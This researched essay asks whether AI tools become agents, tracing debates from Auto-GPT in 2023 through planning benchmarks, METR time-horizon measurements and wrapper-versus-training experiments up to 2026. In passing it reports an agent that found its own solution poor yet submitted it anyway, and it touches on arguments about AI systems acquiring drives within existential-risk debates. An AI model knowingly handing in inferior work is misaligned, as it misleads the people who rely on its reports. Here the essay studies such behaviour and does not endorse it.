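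*Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting*, another post from the same debate, argues that a system can't do long tasks without something like drive. A chess program that wins however its opponent plays behaves as if it wanted checkmate, since it keeps steering the game back towards that result. Reaching a distant goal despite surprises takes the same kind of steering, so on this account the models' failure at long tasks and their apparent lack of wants are "more-or-less the same fact" and will disappear together. If that is right, prompting the model again is a poor substitute for drive. Auto-GPT's loop kept it running, but nothing steered it towards an investment, and it went back to the same Forbes article over and over.

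*Current AIs Provide Nearly No Data Relevant to AGI Alignment* accepts the gap but argues that it leaves the older theory untouched, because that theory was about a different class of system. Its comparison is that studying gorilla brains won't teach anybody how to beat humans in a debate about moral philosophy. But if GPT-4 is too unlike the feared systems for its passivity to count against the theory, then ChaosGPT can't count in the theory's favour either.

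Herd, by contrast, thought Auto-GPT's failure on its "first quick public try" was a poor reason to expect similar agents to fail for long, because people would make more serious attempts than the public had seen. If agency is an advantage, he said, people will add it to each improvement in AI, though they may improve AI in other ways first. He did not know how large the near-term advantage of agency was, calling it "maybe huge, maybe so tiny it's essentially not used".

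Herd was franker about the advantage claim than most of its supporters. He also thought the arguments would "keep on applying forever, if they're correct", and that if language-model agents never worked, whatever came next would face the same pressure. So there is no date by which his position, like Gwern's, could be proved wrong, whereas the sceptic had pointed to something anyone could observe.

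People on Herd's side have since made the commercial half of the argument more directly. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a web page that accompanies Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, explains that AI companies are trying to make their systems agentic because users want it and it makes business sense. One LessWrong reader drew the opposite lesson, reasoning that if adding agency takes deliberate, expensive work, then it does not simply emerge as models become more capable, as some theorists had feared. This is a good argument against those theorists, but the thesis that tools become agents only requires someone to want to pay for that work.

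### Causes and changing concepts

In her April 2023 essay *Why I Am Not an AI Doomer*, Sarah Constantin accepted, by thezvi's account, that people could in principle build a powerful goal-driven AI, that it would threaten humanity's existence, and that stopping it would probably be impossible. But she thought that existing methods were nowhere near producing one and that a wrapper like Auto-GPT would not change this, because real agency requires two things that language models didn't have.

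To work out that it must do one thing to get another, an agent has to know what would happen if it acted differently, so it needs a causal model of the world. Records of what usually happens together don't show this. A reader of the essay gave the example of trees that sway when the wind blows. A system that has only watched would find it hard to work out which causes which, while a child can shake a branch and notice that no wind follows. Auto-GPT's repeated downloads may be a small case of the same weakness, since a person who understood why the first attempt had failed would have known that an identical one would fail too.

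The other missing part was the ability to keep a goal when one's concepts change. A nineteenth-century doctor who blames cholera on bad air might try to keep a town healthy by getting rid of smells. If she learns that the disease comes from the water, almost every step in her plan changes, but she still has the same goal. Constantin's example was a chess program that has learned the game from one way of writing down positions and generally can't use what it knows when positions are written differently.

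Readers replied to both points. One thought that video games could provide the causal data, because a program that plays a game acts and sees the result, and developers can produce that experience cheaply. Another said that anybody could connect a chess program to an image-recognition network, and it would then play from pictures of the board. A third objected that this makes two AIs with some code between them, and the chess program still can't read a picture.

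Their disagreement about chess is about whether agency is easy to add. A wrapper has supplied the missing part if the whole assembly counts as the player, but not if only the chess program does. The assembly is good enough for someone who just wants to play from pictures, because a programmer knew in advance that the input would be pictures. It doesn't help with a change that nobody foresaw, which was Constantin's concern.

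thezvi thought wrappers could eventually give a model as much robustness in its goals as humans have. He didn't expect causality to need separate work either. He could not see how a system could have a working model of the world without it, so he expected causal understanding to improve along with the models. This seems too quick. A model may have learned from books that wind moves trees and still be bad at finding out, by trying things, why its own command failed.

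He also used an idea from her essay to show how much agents might do without real agency. Constantin had distinguished following familiar scripts from examining a situation and looking for something new. An agent that could only follow scripts would fall short of her standard, but thezvi pointed out that scripts make up much of what people do all day, so automating them could be worth a lot of money. Her argument is therefore compatible with the advantage claim over a wide range of ordinary work. She would have been wrong about the ease claim if a language model in a wrapper had been placed in surroundings its builders hadn't prepared it for, worked out how those surroundings behaved, and finished its task.

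Constantin went further than the other sceptics on the attempt claim. She expected most machine learning researchers to go on making small improvements to existing methods, because their profession rewarded that. She thought an advance towards real agency would have to come from "rare maverick dreamer types" willing to work alone for years, and that the financial incentive to solve the problem was not so strong. She therefore doubted that the industry would seriously try to supply what hobbyists' loops lacked. thezvi was confident that she was wrong about this.

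Constantin later came to agree with him. In a later essay, *Rethinking AI*, she wrote that she no longer stood by the original as written and had seriously underrated the industry. For example, she had thought that robots trained with AI made no business sense, but then the robotics company Figure AI raised $675 million from investors including Jeff Bezos, Nvidia, Microsoft and OpenAI. She says her mistake was to reason from what most people are like. Most people may be lazy and conformist, but when a huge amount of money goes to whoever builds the most powerful technology, the market selects the exceptions.

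She also stopped believing that machines would continue to lack whatever makes human intelligence special. But she still thought there was something particular about agency, which humans and other mammals clearly have and the AI models of the time did not. So she conceded the strong form of the claim that people would try to build agents, though she still had some doubt that it would be easy.

### Planning with coloured blocks

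Herd's post *Agentized LLMs will change the alignment landscape* praised GPT-4's planning, but a reader who had spent several days with BabyAGI and AutoGPT commented that getting useful planning out of them was surprisingly hard. Even on a job that should suit a language model, such as writing a series of blog posts from a list, the model tended to stray from the task.

Subbarao Kambhampati's research group at Arizona State University tested how well language models can plan. In *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* (2023), Valmeekam, Sreedharan and colleagues gave GPT-4 and earlier models problems that have been standard in research on automated planning for decades, and a program checked every answer. In the best known, Blocksworld, the task is to stack coloured blocks on a table in a given order. The rules in *PlanBench* (2022), the group's collection of test problems, allow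 a hand four actions: pick up a block from the table, put one down, stack one on another, and unstack one. The hand can hold only one block at a time, and it cannot move a block, or put another on it, while something is on top of it.

An earlier paper with the same main title, *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models*, prints one of the problems with GPT-3's answer. A red block stands on a blue one and a yellow block on an orange one, and the goal is to have orange on top of red. GPT-3 answered with four steps:

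1. Unstack yellow from orange.
2. Put yellow down.
3. Pick up orange.
4. Stack orange on red.

The plan works, but the prompt contained a solved example whose answer had the same four steps with different colours, so GPT-3 could have copied the pattern. If the goal were orange on top of blue, the pattern would fail because red would still be on blue. The correct plan would need two more steps to move red out of the way, and finding them requires tracking where every block is.

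The main test had 600 Blocksworld problems with three to five blocks. Other tests used 200 logistics problems, in which trucks and aeroplanes deliver packages, and two disguised versions of Blocksworld. One version replaced the usual words with misleading ones, so that "pick up" became "attack" and "unstack" became "feast". The other replaced them with random strings. The disguises make no difference to a conventional planning program, which uses only the rules. GPT-4 solved the following numbers of problems when they were given in plain English.

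| Problems | No solved example in the prompt | One solved example |
|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 210 of 600 (35 per cent) | 206 of 600 (34 per cent) |
| Logistics | 15 of 200 (7.5 per cent) | 28 of 200 (14 per cent) |
| Blocksworld, misleading names | 1 of 600 | 26 of 600 (4 per cent) |
| Blocksworld, random names | 0 of 600 | 12 of 600 (2 per cent) |

Asking GPT-4 to write down the blocks' positions after every step barely helped with ordinary Blocksworld problems (214 solved) and raised the number solved with misleading names to only 54. In a separate study, 39 of 50 people (78 per cent) found a valid plan for the one ordinary problem each received. Valmeekam and colleagues concluded that GPT-4 was mostly matching patterns, since changing the names should not affect reasoning from the rules.

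They distinguish two parts of planning: knowing which actions exist and what each does, and putting some of them in an order in which no step spoils another. Language models are good at the first because they were trained on so much text. The group argues that most claims that language models can plan come from tasks like wedding plans, where the order hardly matters or the judge is lenient. BabyAGI's imaginary Glasgow trip went wrong in the order of its steps.

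The group also warns that a user who keeps pointing out mistakes until GPT-4 produces a good plan may have done the planning. They compare this to Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading its questioner's reactions.

This evidence counts against the claim that useful agency is easy to add. The experiments don't test whether people will try to add it or what a competent agent would be worth. If GPT-4, in a loop with no outside help, had solved the disguised problems about as often as the ordinary ones, that result would have refuted the group's reading.

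The best reply comes from one of the group's own experiments. They took 50 problems of each kind that GPT-4 had failed and used VAL, a program that checks a plan against the formal rules and reports which step breaks them. A script sent each report back to GPT-4 and asked for a new plan, up to 15 times. GPT-4 then solved 41 of the 50 Blocksworld problems, after 3.7 rounds on average, and 35 of the 50 logistics problems. It solved only five of the 50 problems with misleading names.

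If those 50 problems were typical of the failures, GPT-4 with a checker would solve about

0.34 + 0.66 × 0.82 = 0.88

of ordinary Blocksworld problems, against 0.34 alone. This is the repair of errors that the 2023 wrappers lacked. So a simple loop around an unchanged model can plan well, provided that something outside the model knows when the plan is wrong. The model can't do the checking itself, since the group's other work found that language models were no better at verifying plans than at writing them.

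The scope of this reply depends on how often such a checker exists. VAL needs a complete formal description of every action and its effects, and nobody has one for the open internet. Software comes closest to having a checker, because a program runs or crashes and a test passes or fails. A privacy policy or a piece of market research can't be checked this way, so sceptics and optimists could both be right about different kinds of work.

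The group also trained GPT-3 on 1,000 Blocksworld problems with their solutions, after which it solved 122 of the 600 test problems. They took this as a sign that such training has limited effect. But GPT-3 had solved only six with one example in the prompt, so a small amount of training raised a weak model's score from 1 to 20 per cent. The model learned by copying finished plans, so the experiment doesn't show what it would have learned from trying its own plans and seeing which ones worked.

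The group also tested GPT-4 as a tool, comparing 49 people who planned without help with 48 who saw its suggestions. It found no significant difference in accuracy, time taken or mental effort. Three of the 48 accepted a wrong suggestion, and two of them submitted it. GPT-4 planned poorly in Blocksworld as an agent, and its advice did not significantly help people there either. The result is therefore evidence about GPT-4's ability to plan, and gives no reason to prefer tools to agents.

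Later work repeated the diagnosis. *What's the Plan?* (2024) traces the problem to the lack of a world model and of search, which means trying out alternative sequences of actions in that model. *Search, Fail, Recover* (2026) still uses Blocksworld to test planning, and describes standard language models as failing reliably beyond a few blocks. But it bases that description on papers from 2023 and 2024, so the description isn't evidence about the strongest models of 2026.

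### The intelligence forklift

On 19 May 2023 the computer scientist Boaz Barak published *GPT as an Intelligence Forklift*, which separates intelligence from agency. With a forklift, Barak can lift more than a weightlifter who is stronger than he is. That strength belongs to the whole system of driver and machine, and he suggested thinking of intelligence in the same way. A model that predicts how a text continues can answer nearly any question that can be put in digital form. Given a year's physics papers, it could try to predict the next one. In principle, it could become arbitrarily intelligent this way and still be a problem-solver with no goals. Its driver may be a person or another AI.

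A reader took Barak to mean that tool AI needn't become agentic. Barak agreed, and added that a tool might be much more intelligent than an agent. When other readers pointed him to Gwern's essay, he said he was not arguing against most of it. He accepted that people can build useful agents, and he did not claim that tools alone would bring the same economic benefits or that humans must always stay in the loop. He therefore denied neither the attempt claim nor the advantage claim, but he disagreed with Gwern about where the intelligence comes from.

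His reason was that learning by acting is slow. He thought that a model's intelligence grows with the computation used to train it, and that developers can't spend trillions of training steps letting a model act and waiting for the results. Learning by predicting text is much faster because a 1,000-word page contains about 1,300 word fragments, and the model can learn something from each. A 50-step agent run at 30 seconds a step takes 25 minutes and may produce only one lesson, that the task succeeded or failed. A million such runs would take about 48 years one after another, or 17 days with a thousand copies running side by side. Seventeen days is feasible, but a million lessons is still very few compared with what text prediction provides.

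Barak compared GPT-4 to a forklift. He pictured a stock-trading agent in which GPT-4 had taken 99.9 per cent of the computing resources, with a few thin layers of adaptation on top. He concluded that if most of any agent's intelligence comes from a model that many other agents can also use, a world of many competing agents is more likely than one dominated by a single agent. He thought that world might be different but no safer.

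This argument is odd among the sceptical ones because it makes agency sound easy to add. If turning a predictor into an agent takes only a thousandth of the computation, a wrapper and a little extra training might be enough. But a step that takes little computation can still take years to get right. The hobbyists of 2023 had GPT-4 as their forklift and a simple wrapper around it, and they got poor results. The metaphor suggests why. A person finds a forklift easy to drive because they already know which load to move and can see when it is slipping. Auto-GPT had no such driver, so GPT-4 had to do the driving as well as the lifting.

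One commenter objected that, in practice, the main ways of producing intelligence or agency tend to produce both. Training a network to accomplish many difficult tasks makes it agentic and also gives it a good picture of the world. The commenter conceded that training a network to predict text gives it mostly intelligence, but cited AutoGPT as evidence that people can very easily turn such a system into an agent, and argued that competition pushes them to do so. However, AutoGPT showed only that the conversion was easy to start. Another commenter replied that a world with clever systems that lack agency can exist "temporarily".

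*Agency in Humans and AI*, a working paper from August 2026, contradicts Barak more directly. It treats agency as a core part of how AI systems can become more intelligent, while Barak treats it as an addition that widens what they can do. Its examples of learning through action are playing games, piloting vehicles and writing programs, and it argues that the evolution of agency in living things did much to drive the evolution of intelligence. But living things evolved without a library of text to learn from, so the comparison doesn't settle how intelligent a machine can become through prediction alone.

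Barak's view is easier to test than most of that year's arguments because it concerns how developers use their computing power and what results they get. If thin layers of adaptation had been enough to produce reliable agents, he would have been right about the forklift, and the claim that agency is easy to add would also have been true. He would have been wrong if developers had needed to devote a large share of training to letting models act and learn from the results, and if those models had then overtaken pure predictors even at answering questions.

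## 2024 to 2026: better wrappers or better-trained models

Nakajima's first BabyAGI had 105 lines of code and finished almost nothing. Mini-SWE-agent, a coding agent from 2025, has about 100 lines at its core and no task queue or vector store. It gets a command from a language model, runs it, returns the output to the model and repeats. With Gemini 3 Pro, a Google model from November 2025, it repaired 74 per cent of the software faults in a standard test, according to the SWE-agent project, which makes it.

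The comparison suggests that the improvement came from the models, but some experiments since 2023 have found that the wrapper matters a great deal. Whether the hobbyists were early or were working on the wrong part of the system depends on which mattered more.

### What developers changed in the models

When developers trained the chat models of early 2023, they mostly had people rate single replies, so little in the training rewarded a model for finishing a fifty-step job. Developers have since used reinforcement learning on such jobs. For example, they put the model in a wrapper with a faulty program and tests that the repaired program must pass. The model attempts the repair many times, ordinary code runs the tests, and the training makes the choices in the successful attempts more likely.

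Suppose the model makes eight attempts and two pass, and in one of those two it noticed that its first edit had changed nothing and opened a different file. Training makes that reaction a little more likely next time, without anyone having to describe it or write code for it. The model can learn to give up on a failed command and to check its work before reporting success in the same way, because both affect whether the tests pass. The wrappers of 2023 could not supply either behavior.

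Barak's objection that a long run yields only one lesson still applies. If a 60-step run fails, the result doesn't show which step was at fault. *SWE-MILE* (2026) proposes giving credit for milestones within a long programming task, so that a run gives more feedback than pass or fail.

Developers also trained models to reason before they answer. Auto-GPT's prompt had asked GPT-4 for thoughts and criticism, and GPT-4 filled in those fields even when it had nothing useful to add. From late 2024, starting with OpenAI's o1-preview, companies sold models that had been trained to write out long reasoning on problems with known answers and rewarded for getting them right. This training encourages models to recheck doubtful steps, which raises the share of errors they correct when they run as agents.

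Context windows grew too. An Auto-GPT run that filled GPT-4's window after 14 steps would last for 562 steps in a window of 200,000 tokens, the size of Claude Opus 4.5's in late 2025. A model's failed attempts can then stay in its context, whereas Auto-GPT relied on a search of the vector store to retrieve them.

Some models also learned to use a screen. Auto-GPT worked through text, which is awkward for software designed for clicking. *CUA-SWE* (2026), a benchmark that combines programming with computer use, lists UI-TARS, which learns to act from screenshots, and OpenCUA, which provides recorded demonstrations of computer use and models trained on them.

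The companies or research groups that trained the models made all four changes to the models themselves. A hobbyist could get these changes only by switching to a newer model.

### One model in several wrappers

Yang, Jimenez and colleagues at Princeton made the best early argument for wrappers in *SWE-agent* (2024). They reasoned that language models are a new kind of computer user and, like people, would benefit from software designed for them. Their wrapper gave the model special commands for searching a code base, viewing and editing files, and running tests. They tried it on SWE-bench, a collection of real problem reports from open-source projects, where the system has to change the code so that the project's tests pass.

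SWE-agent solved 12.5 per cent of the problems, far more than the best earlier systems, in which the model could not act and see the results. The comparison combines two changes, because SWE-agent both let the model try things out and gave it better commands for doing so.

Agentless, by Xia and colleagues, got competitive results without letting the model choose its steps. *SWE-MILE* describes it as a fixed program that takes the model through three stages: finding the faulty code, writing a repair, and checking the repair. By the definitions used here, that is close to a tool with a long set of instructions. If it could compete with agents, the freedom to choose the next action did not yet help much, at least in software repair, where a sensible order of work is known in advance.

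METR (2024), formerly ARC Evals, ran the experiment that best separates the two explanations. It had access to GPT-4 at several points in training, including the raw version that had only learned to predict text, and it had four wrappers of increasing complexity. The basic wrapper let the model do little more than run commands and Python code. The most elaborate added tools for browsing, editing files and looking at images. At every step, it also generated eight possible actions and took the one scored highest by a separate model trained on 8,947 human ratings.

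The test had 195 tasks in 12 families, such as repairing a server, building a simple website, making rough numerical estimates and answering GAIA questions. The success rates, in per cent, were as follows.

| Version of GPT-4 | Wrapper | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Raw, before any chat training | Basic | 5 ± 2 |
| June 2023 release | Basic | 30 ± 6 |
| June 2023 release | Most elaborate | 38 ± 6 |

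OpenAI's further training multiplied the success rate by six. The basic wrapper stayed the same, except that METR added a worked example to the raw model's prompt. Replacing GPT-3.5 with GPT-4 in the best wrapper produced a gain of about the same size. METR's work on the wrapper added eight points, which could have been chance. An AutoGPT release from August 2023 and a LangChain agent both did noticeably worse than the basic wrapper with the same model.

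METR warned that the figures were rough. It had spent only a day or two getting the raw model to behave as an agent, so the 5 per cent is probably too low. It had chosen some tasks partly because an agent of about this strength could do them, which may exaggerate the differences. It also had to do its own further training through OpenAI's public service, which allowed only a limited kind.

Even with those caveats, the result changes how the 2023 wave looks. METR's raw model hardly worked as an agent, and most of what the hobbyists' wrappers relied on, such as following instructions and keeping to a format, came from training that OpenAI had already done. The few pages of code that appeared to turn a plain text predictor into an agent were added to a model that already had these skills.

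### Evidence that wrappers matter more

Other researchers, however, have found large gains from improving a finished model with additions such as wrappers, better prompts and access to tools. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) reviews these improvements and compares them by how much more computing power the original training would have needed to achieve the same gain. Gundlach, Brown and colleagues, who studied newer models, report that some of these techniques were worth a 10- to 100-fold increase in computing power, and one agent wrapper about a tenfold increase.

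Gundlach and colleagues used data on 18 models from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which runs the same models in several wrappers and records both accuracy and cost. In the strongest cases, a wrapper designed for a particular benchmark matched the accuracy of a general one at about a hundredth of the cost. They put the normal fall in price at tenfold per year, so changing the wrapper could be worth two years of progress.

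They also estimated how much of the variation in scores each factor explained. Cost and the choice of benchmark together accounted for about half. The wrapper explained more of the remaining variation than the model did.

This contradicts METR less directly than it seems to. The share of variation that a factor explains depends on how much that factor varies in the sample, and the capable recent models in this sample differ fairly little. If the sample had included GPT-4 before its chat training, the choice of model would have explained much more. Many of the successful wrappers also came from the benchmark's designers, so they may do badly elsewhere, as Gundlach and colleagues admit, whereas the hobbyists of 2023 wanted a wrapper for any goal a user might type.

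The effects also differed between models. On GAIA, moving from the general wrapper to a specialised one helped some models and hurt others. Changing the wrapper could move a model from 20th place to third on a leaderboard. Huang and colleagues had already found that the plain LangChain agent was useless with one model and nearly as good as their own agent with another.

Li, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *AGENCYBENCH*, tested whether models do best in their own makers' wrappers. Their benchmark has 32 scenarios, such as building a board game and then adding features to it, which take 90 tool calls on average. A program or another model scores the results against a list of criteria. When the work falls short, a simulated user tells the agent which criteria it missed, and the agent tries again. For ten of the scenarios, the researchers ran each model in a wrapper of their own and in the agent-building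 kits that Anthropic and OpenAI publish. The scores are percentages.

| Model | AgencyBench's wrapper | Anthropic's kit | OpenAI's kit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 (Anthropic) | 50.8 | 71.3 | 47.1 |
| GPT-5.2 (OpenAI) | 57.4 | 53.5 | 58.7 |
| Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | 46.3 | 45.9 | 46.9 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 50.5 | 44.6 | 37.7 |
| MiniMax M2 | 45.8 | 54.4 | 43.0 |
| GLM-4.6 | 33.6 | 44.2 | 36.0 |

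Claude Opus 4.5 gained 20.5 points in Anthropic's kit. Li and colleagues call this a home-field advantage, but GPT-5.2 gained only 1.3 points in OpenAI's kit, and Gemini 3 Pro scored about the same everywhere. The main evidence for this advantage is therefore one model's result on ten scenarios. Those scenarios were not typical, since in the same wrapper Kimi scored 50.5 on them and 34.2 on the full set.

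### METR's test of Claude Code and Codex

METR had a practical reason to ask the same question. It measures a model's time horizon, which is how long skilled humans need for tasks that the model completes half the time. Critics suspected that METR's plain wrappers were holding the models back, because Anthropic and OpenAI had put a lot of work into their own coding agents, Claude Code and Codex.

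In February 2026, METR (2026) compared its two usual wrappers with Codex and Claude Code. The first wrapper is a bare ReAct loop. In the second, Triframe, one copy of the model gives advice before every action, several copies propose actions and several more rate the proposals. Codex is a simple loop with a better file editor. Claude Code is also a loop, but it can start further copies of the model to search the code or plan. Codex and Claude Code both have much longer prompts than METR's wrappers, including instructions to keep a to-do list on long tasks, as BabyAGI did.

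METR ran Claude Opus 4.5 in two wrappers, ReAct and Claude Code, and GPT-5 in two others, Triframe and Codex. Neither pair showed a statistically significant difference. When METR recalculated the results on many random resamples of the data, Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7 per cent of them. Codex beat Triframe in only 14.5 per cent, so it may have been slightly worse. METR also quadrupled Claude Code's token budget in case the agent was running out, but the result barely changed.

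Claude Opus 4.5 gained 20 points from Anthropic's software in AgencyBench and nothing in METR's test. This may be because METR's agents work alone from start to finish, while AgencyBench has a simulated user who reports what is wrong. METR points out that people mostly use Claude Code and Codex interactively and often check on the work. Its researcher saw GPT-5 in Codex end a run by offering to do more if the user wanted, though there was no user. Opus 4.5 in Claude Code once completed its four-step plan, found that the solution was poor, and submitted it anyway. These agents seem to suit jobs where someone responds to their work. Small samples and a weaker comparison wrapper could also account for part of the gap.

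Neither test shows that wrappers are useless. METR's AutoGPT result suggests that a bad wrapper can ruin a good model's performance. But with a competent model, a plain loop performs nearly as well as the best wrappers on METR's tasks, and any further gain from a better wrapper depends on the model and the task.

### One kind of wrapper, better models

The opposite experiment keeps the wrapper simple and changes the model. The SWE-bench team maintains a separate leaderboard for this, where every model runs in mini-SWE-agent with only a command line. The leaderboard uses SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 problems that human annotators checked for clear descriptions and fair tests.

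When mini-SWE-agent was new, its best score was 65 per cent, with Claude Sonnet 4, while most of the more elaborate agents scored about 70. Gemini 3 Pro later reached 74 per cent in the same simple loop. The first SWE-agent's 12.5 per cent is not directly comparable because it comes from the original benchmark, which includes unclear and unfair problems. The benchmark problems come from public code, so newer models may have seen some of the repairs in training.

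METR's time horizons cover a longer period. METR (2026) published a revised table in January, using 228 tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. For each model, METR fits a curve showing how the chance of success falls as tasks take humans longer. The time horizon is the task length at which that chance is 50%, so it measures difficulty. Agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they finish.

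| Model | Released | 50% time horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (first version) | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 60 minutes | 32 to 106 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 121 minutes | 74 to 201 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 214 minutes | 117 to 480 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 320 minutes | 170 to 729 |

Claude Opus 4.5 ran in ReAct and GPT-5 in Triframe. METR tested GPT-4 on an older system, where METR mostly used Triframe and Modular, a simple loop that closely resembles ReAct. METR originally developed Triframe for o1-preview, so GPT-4 probably ran in Modular. If so, GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.5 ran in nearly the same kind of loop. The time horizon grew about 91-fold between them.

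METR also compared results from its old testing system with those from a new one, which used a different wrapper and different prompts. Among five models, GPT-4o changed the most, falling from 9.2 minutes to 6.0. Two models did significantly better on the old system. A change of wrapper could thus alter a result by about 50%, which is much smaller than the difference between GPT-4 and Opus 4.5.

The compounding formula gives some idea of what a 91-fold increase requires. Suppose, for simplicity, that a task contains one step for every minute that a human would take. To succeed half the time on 3.5 steps, a model has to get each step right about 82 per cent of the time. To succeed half the time on 320 steps, it needs

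0.5^(1/320) ≈ 0.998

or about one unrepaired error in 460 steps, compared with one in six. METR's data also show the limits of this picture. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third and always failed on another third. If failures were only a matter of unlucky steps, the same task would sometimes succeed and sometimes fail. A large part of what separates models must be whether they can do a given kind of work at all.

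### The newest measurements

The next models were too capable for the test to measure well. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, a time horizon of about 12 hours, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, does not take this estimate literally, because the suite has few very long tasks and the human times for those are often guesses. METR had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more.

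In March METR corrected a statistical mistake that affected its figures, so the values in the January table are slightly out of date. In May METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its current results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists that model at 16 hours or more, which is best read as a sign that the test lacked tasks difficult enough to measure the model's limit.

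In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published METR's next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), whose full title adds that the capabilities "are getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, METR added much longer tasks and some open-ended ones, and some abilities were still growing exponentially. But METR's staff judged none of the models' designs for new AI tests useful, and the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

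This uneven progress suggests that the gains came mainly from reinforcement learning, which needs a result that a program can check. Coding and mathematics provide such results, but reinforcement learning is much harder to use where success is vague or takes months to confirm, as in choosing a direction for research. Better wrappers, or models that simply knew more, would be less likely to produce gains concentrated where answers can be checked. Checking also mattered in Valmeekam and colleagues' 2023 block-stacking experiment, where GPT-4 planned well only when an outside program checked its plans. Developers have since used such checkers in training, and the models keep part of the benefit without the checker.

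It is hard to say exactly how much of the improvement came from reinforcement learning, since the models of 2025 and 2026 also differ from GPT-4 in size, training text and reasoning. METR's comparison of raw and trained GPT-4 isolates the effect of later training for one model in 2023. No experiment cited here does the same for Claude Opus 4.5.

Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, doubts that the horizons are much of a guide to ordinary work. He argues that mechanically scored tasks tend to be clear-cut, and that data from inside OpenAI and Google show much shorter horizons on real jobs. By his account, between June and October 2026 the length of real tasks that OpenAI's systems complete 80 per cent of the time grew far more slowly than extrapolations of METR's chart predicted. METR accepts part of this, saying that its two-hour tasks resemble what a new employee or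 freelancer could do in that time without knowing the project, and that agents do worse on messier work.

Naam still calls the abilities impressive. An agent with even a much shorter horizon on messy work would be far ahead of one that couldn't get past a Forbes article.

### Whether people let the agents run

In software, at least, agents have become good enough to test the advantage claim, that they will displace tools.

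Anthropic is a useful case because its staff can use the strongest agents and have good reason to work fast. METR spent 11 weeks there in 2026. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR found benchmark scores for Anthropic's models had grown about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (interval 1.5 to 2.8), and attributed most of the acceleration to AI. But most of the benefit came from researchers using the models as assistants while remaining in control, though METR saw signs that fully autonomous work would soon matter more.

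The staff's own estimates were much higher. People who used the best internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI. The figure comes from informal polls and interviews. The company's progress had only doubled in speed, so either people overestimate the help they get or much of the time they save goes into things that don't speed up model development.

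A coding agent such as Claude Code edits files and runs commands by itself, so it is an agent by the definition used here, even if the word "assistant" might make it sound like a tool. The programmer sets the goal, checks in from time to time and decides whether to keep the result, but no longer carries out the individual steps.

Gwern's arithmetic explains why they might keep it for now. Take a job that would cost a person 120 minutes. An agent does it unattended, the person spends 30 minutes reviewing the result, and if it is wrong the person does the job by hand. Assume that the review catches every failure. At a success rate s, the person spends on average

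30 + (1 − s) × 120 minutes

| Agent's success rate | Person's time with review | Share of that time spent on review | Bad results if nobody reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 per cent | 90 minutes | 33 per cent | 1 in 2 |
| 80 per cent | 54 minutes | 56 per cent | 1 in 5 |
| 95 per cent | 36 minutes | 83 per cent | 1 in 20 |

At a 50 per cent success rate, the agent already saves half an hour per job, but its work still needs review. At 95 per cent, reviewing takes up most of the person's remaining time and seldom finds anything. The temptation to stop reviewing therefore grows as agents improve, and it has probably been weak until recently. Continued checking in 2026 is not yet evidence against the advantage claim, but it would be if people kept checking everything after reviews had mostly stopped finding errors.

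Events so far fit a moderate version of the claim. People have adopted agents for work whose results are easy to check, and they now judge the outcome instead of doing the steps. AI companies are trying for more. *If Anyone Builds It* quotes Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, predicting in January 2025 that the first agents might "join the workforce" that year, and notes that Microsoft built its 2025 developer conference around agents. Both companies sell agents, so these examples are better evidence of how hard they are trying than of what customers do.

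### Trained agency and wrapped agency

If laboratories made the working agents by training them, it isn't obvious that any tool became an agent. GPT-4 as OpenAI released it never became a reliable agent, and OpenAI and its rivals built other models.

Tallinn's loop, the 2012 commenters' predictions and the hobbyists' wrappers all relied on the assumption that changing the last line of Karnofsky's program from "report" to "execute" would be enough. The laboratories changed the calculation in the middle of the program by running the "execute" version many times and training on the results. This differs from connecting a finished adviser to the internet, and it fits Karnofsky's 2016 view that reinforcement learning might make an agent easier to build than a tool.

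But Gwern never claimed that a wrapper would turn a tool into an agent, and much of his case was about systems that learn from acting. On that reading, a company's product changes from tool to agent. OpenAI sold a chat model in 2023, found that customers wanted it to finish jobs, and trained its successors to do so. The trained agents are better evidence for Gwern's argument than successful wrappers would have been, because a wrapped GPT-4 learned nothing from acting.

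The developments of 2024 to 2026 weaken the claim that tools easily become agents. Once a company has trained a model to act, a hundred lines of code can turn it into a working agent, so anyone who looked only at the code in 2026 could think that the conversion had always been easy. The hard part is training the model, which hobbyists could not have done in a weekend.

It has become easier to turn an agent into a tool than to turn a tool into an agent, which took years. A person can make a trained agent into a tool by having it ask before each command, or by taking away its commands and reading its advice. This illustrates Gwern's short proof, since an agent can always decline to act.

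Wrappers and training have also become harder to separate. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that Anthropic can train Claude by reinforcement learning inside Claude Code and adjust Claude Code to suit Claude, so that the two improve together in a way outsiders can't copy. They admit that their data can't show that this is happening, but it would explain why Claude Opus 4.5 did so well in Anthropic's kit. Li and colleagues suspect that the makers of GLM-4.6 and MiniMax M2, which also gained in that kit, may have trained them for it. If so, a wrapper can help a model both during training and in use, whereas one written after training can help only in use.

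RobertM argues that people will add the means of acting even if a laboratory declines to. That is true of the loop but much less true of the training, which takes large amounts of computing power and which far fewer people can do. A laboratory that wanted its model to stay an adviser could decline to train it on long tasks, and a hobbyist's wrapper would then probably do about as well as Auto-GPT did. This protection ends when any laboratory releases a trained agent that people can download.

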